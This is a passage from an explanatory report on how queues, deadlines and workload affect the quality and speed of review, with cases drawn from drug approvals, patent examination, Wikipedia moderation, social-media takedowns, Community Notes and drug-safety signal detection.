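A request that reaches the reviewer's inbox may still have to wait behind others. How long it waits depends mostly on how close the reviewer is to full capacity, and delays grow sharply near the limit. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of μ requests an hour, and λ requests an hour arrive at random moments. If review times also vary randomly (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), the average time from arrival to decision is:

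average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table applies this to a reviewer who needs a minute per request on average, so that μ is 60.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of requests waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

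Going from 48 requests an hour to 57 increases the work by 19% but quadruples the delay, because a reviewer can't use idle time to work ahead. When six requests arrive together, the reviewer can clear the backlog only in later spare time, which falls from 12 minutes an hour to three.

Careful reading becomes very expensive near capacity. If the reviewer spends 63 seconds on each request instead of 60, the average delay at 48 requests an hour rises from 5 minutes to 6.6. At 57 an hour, it rises from 20 minutes to seven hours. (That is a long-run average, and a queue would take far longer than a working day to reach it.)

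Delays also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

average wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The simpler formula assumes that c² is 1. If every review took exactly a minute, c² would be zero and the wait would halve. A few very long reviews increase the average wait, because they delay everything behind them.

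Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI assistance can create such jobs. In their example, a person needs an hour to do a task alone. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of the time misses an error that later takes more than two hours to repair. AI reduces the average work per task to 51 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because the manual queue is then so close to capacity that the time saved outweighs the effect of the added variability. Bursts of requests lengthen waits in much the same way as uneven review times do.

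### Waiting for a batch to fill

If a system holds requests until it has collected a batch of B, the first request waits for B − 1 more to arrive and the last doesn't wait at all. The average added wait is therefore:

(B − 1) / (2λ)

When requests arrive at 48 an hour and go to the reviewer in batches of 25, the average request waits 15 minutes for its batch to fill. If the reviewer starts the batch at once and takes a minute per request, the average request then waits another 12 minutes behind others in the batch. Including its own review, it takes 28 minutes to get a decision, compared with five minutes when requests go to the reviewer one at a time.

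Unlike queueing delay, batch delay grows as requests become less frequent. At 12 requests an hour, waiting to fill a batch of 25 delays each request by an hour on average, even though the reviewer is idle most of the time. A system can avoid this by sending whatever has accumulated at fixed intervals. With a 15-minute interval, the average wait for delivery is 7.5 minutes, however few requests arrive.

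### When checking everything costs too much

Faced with a long queue, a reviewer can let requests wait or check them less thoroughly. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a rational reviewer would do. The reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and chooses the review time r that minimises this cost:

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the reviewer's time, with each hour weighted by θ to reflect the delay it imposes on everything else in the queue. The second term is the expected damage from a missed error. K is the damage a missed error does, and e^(−κr) is the share of errors that remain undetected after r hours of checking. More skilled reviewers have a higher κ, and a reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute of checking than in the one before.

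Checking an item initially reduces expected damage at a rate of κKπ and costs θ, so it is worth starting only if π exceeds θ / (κK). The reviewer passes any item below that threshold unchecked. A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold.

In the paper's worked example, tasks arrive at a constant rate but risky drafts become more common. Risky drafts take longer to check and cause more repairs, so the queue grows and reviewer time becomes three times as valuable. This raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. The table shows what the formula then implies for drafts at three levels of perceived risk.

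| Perceived chance of an error | Checking time before | Share of errors caught before | Checking time after | Share of errors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 47% | None | 0% |
| 60% | 52 minutes | 82% | 18 minutes | 45% |

In the signal detection model, a reviewer should flag items more readily when problems become more common. In the queueing model, reviewers instead check each draft less when problems become more common, because time spent on one draft delays the others. Some of the errors they miss come back as repairs, which take up more of the same team's time.

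The model is purely theoretical, with no data on real reviewers. Its reviewer is rational only if θ and K reflect the true costs. Since reviewers seldom see the harm from a miss, they would probably set K too low and check less than they should. Reviewers at the software company described earlier approved more changes without comment as their workload doubled, which fits the model but could have other causes.

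### Drug approvals close to a deadline

US drug regulation offers a test of how deadlines affect real decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on 90% of applications by a set deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For standard drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997.

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious safety labels, but said the agency's records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the original analysis found serious safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near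 a deadline and 3% of others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could noticeably change the result.

A follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that drug approvals piled up just before deadlines. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. When the limit for standard drugs was cut from 12 months to 10, the peak moved too.

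Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is especially uncertain.

Drugs approved near a deadline might be harder to judge, since the FDA can approve easy ones early. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many drugs already treated the same condition. They also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and still found more problems with the drugs approved near a deadline. But they couldn't adjust for every difference in difficulty that the reviewers saw. The study covers only approved drugs, so it can't show whether deadlines also led to hasty rejections.

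The finding remains disputed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two papers, from 2008 and 2017, that challenge it. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli co-wrote both.

In their own study, Cohen and colleagues looked for rushes that no formal deadline could explain. Across the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. None of these regulators had a formal December quota, so Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

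Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months of the same year. The estimate is 23% in the US (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 51%) and 18% in Europe (6% to 32%). In years when a larger share of approvals came in December, each December drug drew more reports, as one would expect if a heavier workload made review worse.

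Reports of adverse effects are a poor measure of a drug's danger, because widely used drugs generate more of them. But the difference remained after adjusting for US market size. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and drugs whose submission dates made them due in December drew no more reports than usual, so companies probably weren't timing risky applications to benefit from the rush.

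Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. For that figure, they assume that the rush caused the whole difference and that the drugs caused the reported deaths. They point out that faster approval could help patients overall if regulators are usually too cautious, but that would not justify relaxing standards only in December. One remedy they suggest is a "holding tank" in which drugs approved during a rush get a second look in January before going on sale.

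### Examiners who get fewer hours

The effect of having less time is easier to isolate in patent examination. A decision may take years to arrive, but a US examiner spends only about 19 hours on an application. The patent office sets the hours by technology and examiner grade, and cuts them by 10 to 15% with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14.

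Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive systematically better inventions. As an examiner's allotted time per application fell by half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, after accounting for years of experience.

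Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources. The law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

Promotion to the top grades cuts the hours examiners are allotted and also lets them sign off on decisions without a senior colleague's review, which could itself make them more lenient. Lower promotions cut the hours without changing that authority, and Frakes and Wasserman use this difference to help separate the two effects.

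It is harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. Owners renewed them less often and other patents cited them less, which suggests they were less valuable, but neither measure shows that a patent was invalid. Some of the extra grants could have been good applications that a less hurried examiner would have wrongly rejected.

### Inspectors near the end of a shift

Food inspectors also find less as the day goes on, though here time pressure is harder to separate from tiredness. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed food-safety inspections, including 5,328 that were an inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second. Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. If that decline compounds, the fifth inspection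 would produce 12% fewer citations than the first.

Inspectors issued 5.1% fewer citations when an inspection risked running past the end of their shift. This suggests that they hurry to get home, since tiredness alone wouldn't depend on when the shift ends. Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a kitchen with worse compliance.

The main threat to these results is that kitchens visited late in the day may differ from those visited early, for example because they are preparing for dinner rather than just opening. Inspection records also don't show whether an inspector missed a violation or there was none.

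### The judges and their lunch

A case's position in the queue can be misleading, as a famous study of parole hearings shows. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. They cautiously suggested mental depletion as the cause, but that explanation holds only if the order of cases is effectively random.

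Critics interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and officials, and learned that cases weren't heard in random order. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Putting them last would lower the success rate late in a session even if the judges never tired. But a gap of 20 percentage points can't by itself account for a fall from 65% to nearly zero.

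Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show how scheduling could produce more of the decline in favourable rulings. Stafford (2016), in *Rational judges, not extraneous factors in decisions*, explains that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. Judges could probably guess a case's length beforehand from clues such as the thickness of the file. If six minutes remain before lunch, a judge who wants to finish on time will put off a seven-minute case but may start a five-minute one, so the last ruling before lunch will tend to be a refusal. The success rate would therefore fall before each break even if the judge decided every case as they would have in the morning.

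Glöckner concluded that the original study overestimated the effect, so a smaller effect is still possible. The same problem can affect any comparison based on queue position, and it did affect the raw catch rates from Norwegian breast screening.

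## What is lost when content is reviewed after publication instead of before?

A long review queue causes different harm depending on whether the items in it are already public. Most websites publish users' posts immediately and remove those that break the rules later, so harmful posts can spread while they wait for review. If a site reviews posts before publishing them, both harmful and harmless posts stay hidden while they wait. Several language editions of Wikipedia have tried both arrangements.

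### Holding edits until someone approves them

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo ("revert") bad edits when they notice them. In 2008, German Wikipedia introduced a system called Flagged Revisions, which some other editions later adopted. Edits by trusted users still appear immediately. An edit by a newcomer or someone without an account is held in a queue, and most readers see the last approved version of the article until a volunteer reviews the edit.

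In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared the 12 months before and after 17 Wikipedia editions switched to prepublication moderation. They expressed each monthly count in standard deviations for that edition because the editions vary enormously in size. They gave each edition its own underlying trend, then estimated the average jump when the system started and any change in slope afterwards. Because the editions switched at different times, a single event affecting all of Wikipedia is unlikely to explain the results.

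| Jump when the system started, in standard deviations | People without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that readers could see before someone reverted them | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits, visible or not | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The first row shows a large, clear fall. The other rows show weaker evidence of a decline among people without accounts, and the remaining figures could be due to chance. Newcomers became very slightly less likely to return. The share of edits that volunteers reverted did not clearly change, so the prospect of review doesn't seem to have made contributors more careful. The study could have missed changes smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and Tran and colleagues conclude that any effects on the volume or quality of contributions were moderate at most.

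These results don't measure the reviewers' catch rate, because the study counted an edit as low-quality only if someone reverted it. Suppose people make 100 bad edits. Without the hold, volunteers eventually revert 90 of them, all after readers could see them. With the hold, reviewers reject 70 and approve 30, and volunteers later revert 10 of those 30. The number of reverted edits that readers could see falls from 90 to 10, or by 89%, although the reviewers caught only 70% of the bad edits. If nobody looked at approved edits again, that number would fall to zero and the hold would seem to stop every bad edit. A good edit that a reviewer wrongly rejected would also count as a bad edit kept from readers.

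Volunteers in the study reverted roughly as many edits as they had previously, but they made far more of those reverts before the public saw the edit. The study is therefore much better evidence about the timing of reverts than about the reviewers' skill.

### Backlogs and resistance

Despite this success, most editions never adopted the system, and some that did later cut it back. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, looked for the reasons in 67 documents, mostly discussions among Wikipedia's volunteers, and in seven interviews. One reason was the backlog. The study collected these waiting times for pages with pending edits:

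| Edition | Median wait | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

German Wikipedia had nearly 20,000 users with review rights, about eight times as many as Russian Wikipedia.

If a trusted user updates an article that already contains an unreviewed edit, the update stays hidden too, because it builds on unapproved text. One small unreviewed edit can therefore leave readers with an increasingly outdated article. Some smaller editions asked to show the newest version by default, with a notice that it was unreviewed. That removed the delay but let readers see vandalism again.

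Reviewers also disagreed about what approval meant. Some thought they only had to stop obvious vandalism, while others wanted approval to mean that an article was accurate. Without an agreed definition of a bad edit, nobody can say what share of bad edits reviewers catch. Other volunteers objected to creating a class of users with power over newcomers' work, or feared that people would lose interest if their edits didn't appear at once.

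Little of this debate relied on measurements. Hungarian administrators turned the system off for a time in 2017 to see whether more newcomers would stay, and noticed no effect. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped introducing the system to new editions that year. An interviewee later asked the Foundation's staff for the figures behind that decision and found only a general feeling that the system was harmful.

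English Wikipedia's volunteers decided early on that they couldn't review edits to every article before publication. After years of trials, they settled on holding edits mainly to articles that people vandalise often but otherwise edit infrequently. German Wikipedia's volunteers voted 905 to 362 to keep holding edits to all articles. Holding edits seems to work best when there are enough reviewers to clear the queue within hours, or when the queue is limited to the riskiest items.

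### When the fastest checker stops working

English Wikipedia relies heavily on software to undo vandalism after publication. One program, ClueBot NG, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment. Without the bot, reverting edits took almost twice as long. Volunteers at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during an outage, but according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), the share eventually reached the same level as when the bot was running.

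The outages therefore reduced how much vandalism was caught quickly, but not how much was caught eventually. The bot normally made most of its reverts within a minute of the edit, and no other tool made these early reverts during the outages. If people read an article 120 times an hour, vandalism that lasts one minute reaches about two readers, and vandalism that lasts six hours reaches 720.

The typical delay for all edits may also understate the effect on edits the bot would have handled, since some could have lasted hours instead of a minute. The share of edits that people eventually revert leaves out vandalism that nobody ever finds, with or without a bot.

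### How much a late removal prevents

Removing a social media post after publication prevents only the views it hasn't yet received. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, call this effect "prevented dissemination". They built a model to predict how much engagement (likes, comments and shares) a Facebook post would eventually attract, then compared the prediction with the engagement that removed posts had already received. Removal prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement.

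Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025) describes a study of more than 2.6 million posts from news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, so Facebook would have had to remove it by then to prevent the other half.

The researchers couldn't tell why each post disappeared, and most of the removed posts were some kind of spam. The 24–30% figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Facebook acts on threats or incitement.

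The top 1% of English-language posts attracted 58% of engagement. Moderators who could check only one post in a hundred would cover that 58% if they perfectly predicted which posts would be most popular, but about 1% if they chose at random.

### Choosing which post to check first

Large platforms therefore don't review posts simply in order of arrival. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software ranks posts by how fast they are spreading, how severe the harm could be and how likely they are to break the rules. Facebook's parent company, Meta, lists the same three factors in its account of how it prioritises human review. A simple way to combine them is:

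expected harm from an hour's delay = chance of a violation × harm per view × views in the next hour

The table applies this to four invented posts, with the harm from one view of a spam link set at 1.

| Post | Chance of a violation | Harm per view | Views in the next hour | Expected harm from an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam link | 95% | 1 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Threat in a small group | 90% | 50 | 30 | 1,350 |
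| New video that may incite violence | 30% | 50 | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| The same video a week later | 30% | 50 | 20 | 300 |

An hour's delay in reviewing a new video allows 2,000 times as many views as the same delay a week later, because by then most of its audience has already seen it. A moderator who worked through the oldest reports first would spend time on week-old posts while new ones spread. The urgency of a review depends on how many more views the post will get, so a large past audience isn't by itself a reason to hurry.

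Ranking has weaknesses too. Views are a poor measure of harm when a threat is aimed at one person, and a low-ranked post may wait indefinitely if more urgent ones keep arriving. If the software wrongly rates a harmful post as harmless, a human reviewer may never see it.

Ranking by likelihood also puts the most probable violations first, so violations become rarer as moderators work down the queue. The prevalence effect could make moderators less ready to flag posts near the end. Comparing catch rates by position wouldn't show whether this happens, because later posts may also be harder to judge.

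### Removal times in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the entries for 2024 that platforms had labelled as illegal content. They estimated an average time from posting to removal of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These estimates are probably too low because the fitted curve gives little weight to very long delays.

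Differences in the types of cases make YouTube and TikTok harder to compare. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's entries and took 276 days on average, while copyright was not among the main categories reported for TikTok. Average times were similar for hate speech, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, but differed widely for child endangerment, at 88 days on YouTube and 1 day on TikTok.

Most of the delay in acting on illegal posts probably comes before a moderator is involved. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours from notification to action, so illegal posts seem to spend much of their time online before anyone detects or reports them. Facebook (2019) similarly said that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it. Hiring more reviewers would do little about either problem.

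Truong and colleagues also simulated how delay affects the spread of illegal posts in a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the number of times people saw illegal content by about 95% or more. When it took one day on average, it cut that number by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. The researchers assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones and left out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

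Faster removal could also lead to more mistakes. A former German law gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, and critics feared that platforms would delete legal posts to avoid fines. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases. For the rest, they suggest showing the post to fewer people while a moderator assesses it. This reduces the harm a post can do during review without fully blocking one that may be legal.

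### Moderators' speed and accuracy

Evidence from outside the platforms can measure how long a post stayed up, but not how well moderators judged it. The EU database records when a platform published and removed a post, but not when anyone detected it or how long a moderator looked at it. It contains only cases where the platform acted, so it omits harmful posts that moderators saw and left up. Neither this database nor the Facebook engagement data can show how catch rates vary with quotas, batch size or the order of posts.

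Platforms' internal measures don't automatically fill that gap. According to TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for people who do this work, teams count "closes" (finished items) and "actions" (decisions that lead to a step such as removal). Some teams also count items that needed no review, such as posts already deleted.

The number of items a moderator closes is an unreliable guide to reading time, because some items may need no review. A quota of 400 items in an eight-hour shift seems to allow 72 seconds per item, but if 100 of them need no review and take no time, the moderator has 96 seconds for each of the others. Like the override rate, the action rate (the share of closed items that lead to action) doesn't show how many violations moderators missed. To calculate a catch rate, a platform would also have to recheck a sample of the posts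 its moderators left up.

### Corrections that arrive after the audience

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes posts immediately but holds corrections for approval. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This guards against partisan notes, but the original post keeps spreading while volunteers rate the note.

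*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours, and a mean of 65.7, from a post to its first helpful note. Once written, a note took a median of 6.2 hours to earn a helpful rating, so approval is only part of the delay. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which notes took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. It also describes a study in which 99.3% of misleading posts received a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took about a day. Replies need no approval, but they are easy to overlook and may be wrong.

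Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured how much is lost to the delay. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which eventually displayed one. They compared each of these 6,757 with a combination of posts without a displayed note that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Notes cut subsequent reposts by 46.1%, but total reposts by 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that about a quarter of the reposts expected without a note were still to come when the note appeared. The third column below uses the same calculation.

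| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Share of reposts still to come | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

For the first two days, notes on X posts remained fairly persuasive to people who saw them, but they lost most of their overall effect because fewer reposts were left to prevent. Posts that got notes quickly may have differed in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. X has made the system faster since 2023 and now automatically adds existing notes to posts that reuse the same images or links.

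A very late note may even increase engagement with a post. In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies than expected after the note appeared, possibly because the note drew attention to posts people had stopped reading.

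## When does reading drug-safety reports together reveal more than reading each as it arrives?

Reviewers often can't tell from a single report whether a new drug caused a patient's jaundice, however closely they read it, because the illness may have had another cause. A moderator, by contrast, can usually tell from a threatening post alone that it breaks the rules. Drug regulators therefore look for patterns across many reports, which is a central part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use. Trials before approval can't replace this monitoring because they are too small to detect rare reactions. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case.

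The process starts when a doctor, patient or drug company reports a suspected reaction. In the EU, the report goes into EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs. In the US, it goes to the FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaced an older database in March 2026, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

Specialists then screen the database for safety signals. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a signal as information that suggests a new causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, when the link or aspect is likely enough to be worth checking. EU regulators validate and confirm the signal, and an expert committee assesses it. The committee may decide that routine monitoring is enough, ask the company for more data or recommend action, such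 as a new warning.

EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows how few signals come out of a very large number of reports:

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Those that EMA passed on and the committee assessed | 33 |
| All signals the committee assessed, including 27 from national regulators | 60 |
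| Signals that led to updated product information | 26 |

EMA closed 894 of its 1,201 potential signals without passing them on. The committee finished 39 assessments, and 26 of them led to an update. One concerned circulatory shock and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the hard-stop trial described earlier. We can't calculate a catch rate from these figures because nobody knows how many real side effects the reports contained.

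### Twelve reports out of 400

A common way to find patterns is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied to British reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports for the drug that mention the event, and b is the number that don't. c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 12 of a drug's 400 reports mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports for all other drugs. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the PRR is 6.

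The table shows how the evidence would build up if the mentions arrived at a steady rate.

| Reports for the drug | Reports that mention the event | PRR | 95% confidence interval | Chance of at least that many mentions if the drug doesn't cause the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.9 to 42 | 15% |
| 67 | 2 | 6.0 | 1.5 to 23 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 2.0 to 18 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.7 to 13 | 0.06% |
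| 400 | 12 | 6.0 | 3.4 to 11 | 0.0001% |

The PRR is about 6 from the first mention, but it means very little at that point because a regulator that monitors thousands of substances would constantly see single mentions like this. By the twelfth mention, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

In a study in EMA's research catalogue, Alvarez and colleagues counted a drug and an event as a possible signal if there were at least three reports and the lower end of the interval was above 1. In this example, the third mention would meet that rule.

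Reading the first two reports more carefully probably wouldn't have helped. Even if the drug had no effect on the liver, about two of its 400 reports would mention liver failure, so perhaps two of the 12 are coincidences. The reports may not show which two.

### What the ratio can hide

The PRR compares shares of reports rather than patients. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, so a PRR of 6 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. If news coverage of a harmless rash brought in 600 extra reports about the same drug, the 12 liver reports would become 1.2% of the total and the PRR would fall to 2.4, although the danger to the liver would be unchanged.

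Duplicate reports cause the opposite error. A doctor and a drug company may both report the same patient. If the 12 reports described only six patients, the corrected PRR would be 3. In 2025, EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and created 106,666 merged records.

Pooling reports can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose the PRR is 6 among people over 65, who account for a tenth of the drug's reports, and 1 among everyone else. If the event is equally common in both groups' reports for other drugs, the overall PRR is only 1.5. One of the most serious signals of 2025 concerned older people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine.

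For these reasons, reviewers can use a high PRR only to decide what to investigate. They still have to read the individual reports and weigh them against other data, as *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025) describes.

### How often to look

If a pattern becomes detectable at a random moment, reviewers can first see it at the next screening, which is half an interval away on average. That delay is 3.5 days if screening is weekly, about 15 days if it is monthly and three months if it is six-monthly. The EU system produces statistical summaries for each substance every one, three or six months.

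The steps after screening take longer. When the EU committee asks a company for more data, it usually allows two months for the answer and 60 days for its own assessment, according to EMA. Moving from monthly to weekly screening would save about 12 days in a process that takes at least four months, while moving from six-monthly to monthly screening would save about 11 weeks.

Lawmakers and regulators once favoured fixed intervals but now mostly let the frequency depend on risk. In 2007, the US Congress told the FDA to screen its database every two weeks. In 2016, it dropped the two-week interval by replacing "bi-weekly screening" with "screenings". A 2019 draft of the FDA's best practices had staff review newer drugs weekly for three years after approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Postmarketing Safety* (2019). The final version, FDA (2024), sets out risk-based principles for how often and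 how extensively staff should monitor a product.

A 2017 EU guideline called for companies to check EudraVigilance at least every six months, after an earlier proposal had suggested every two weeks for some products, according to the trade article *EudraVigilance*. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) now calls for a frequency "proportionate to the risk", the drug's known safety profile and its other characteristics.

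Some evidence suggests that extra reviews add little when someone is already monitoring the reports. The 2007 law also required the FDA to summarize each drug's reports 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The FDA studied whether these summaries affected its regulatory actions and concluded that they largely duplicated its ongoing surveillance. Congress dropped the requirement in 2016. However, the FDA was judging its own work, and its finding may not apply where nobody monitors reports continuously.

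An EU pilot had companies screen EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Regulators were screening the same database, so the companies may have had little left to find.

Evidence on whether pooling reports detects problems sooner is more favourable. EMA's annual report cites a 2010 study by Alvarez and colleagues to support its view that statistical analysis of large collections of reports allows timely detection. The study was retrospective, so it could show when a statistic would have raised an alert, but not whether a busy reviewer would have acted on it.

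### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Each look at the data gives chance another opportunity to produce a false alarm. Suppose a harmless drug has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold on any one test. If a regulator tested each month's reports separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Regulators usually test all the reports received so far. Because successive tests share data, the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than if each test used only new reports. In the standard calculation for normally distributed data, the risk reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 25% after 20. It keeps growing, and with unlimited tests a harmless drug is certain to cross the threshold.

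Sequential tests, which statisticians developed in the 1940s for inspecting manufactured goods, correct for this by using a threshold that allows for repeated looks. One simple version compares how well the reports fit two possibilities, that the drug multiplies the event's frequency by r and that it has no effect:

likelihood ratio = rⁿ × e^(−(r − 1)μ)

Here n is the number of mentions so far, and μ is the number expected if the drug has no effect. If a regulator raises a signal only when the ratio reaches 20, a harmless drug has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever triggering one, however often the regulator checks.

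In the liver example, suppose the regulator wants to detect a tripling, so r is 3. At the third mention, μ is 0.5 and the ratio is 9.9. At the fourth, μ is 0.67 and the ratio is 21, which is enough for a signal. The signal comes one mention later than under the three-report rule, a delay of about a month if the drug draws 400 reports a year.

With this threshold, continuous testing is never slower than periodic testing. If the fourth mention arrives on the second day of a month, a continuous test flags it that day, while a test at the end of the month flags it four weeks later. A periodic test could recover some of the lost time by using a slightly lower threshold, because it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

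The guarantee covers only one drug and one event. Among 1,000 harmless drug-event pairs, up to about 50 would still trigger a signal on average. The guarantee also requires a reliable value for μ, which is hard to get from voluntary reports because people report more after publicity. Health records suit the method better because they show how many people received a product and how often the event normally occurs.

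### When one report is enough

Some reports need attention before any pattern exists. Under the EU's Directive 2001/83/EC, companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction and 90 days to report a non-serious one from within the EU. "Serious" covers deaths, life-threatening reactions, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. US regulations set a 15-day limit for reactions that are both serious and unexpected, and let companies put most others in periodic reports. These limits apply to sending information, unlike drug-approval deadlines, which require a decision.

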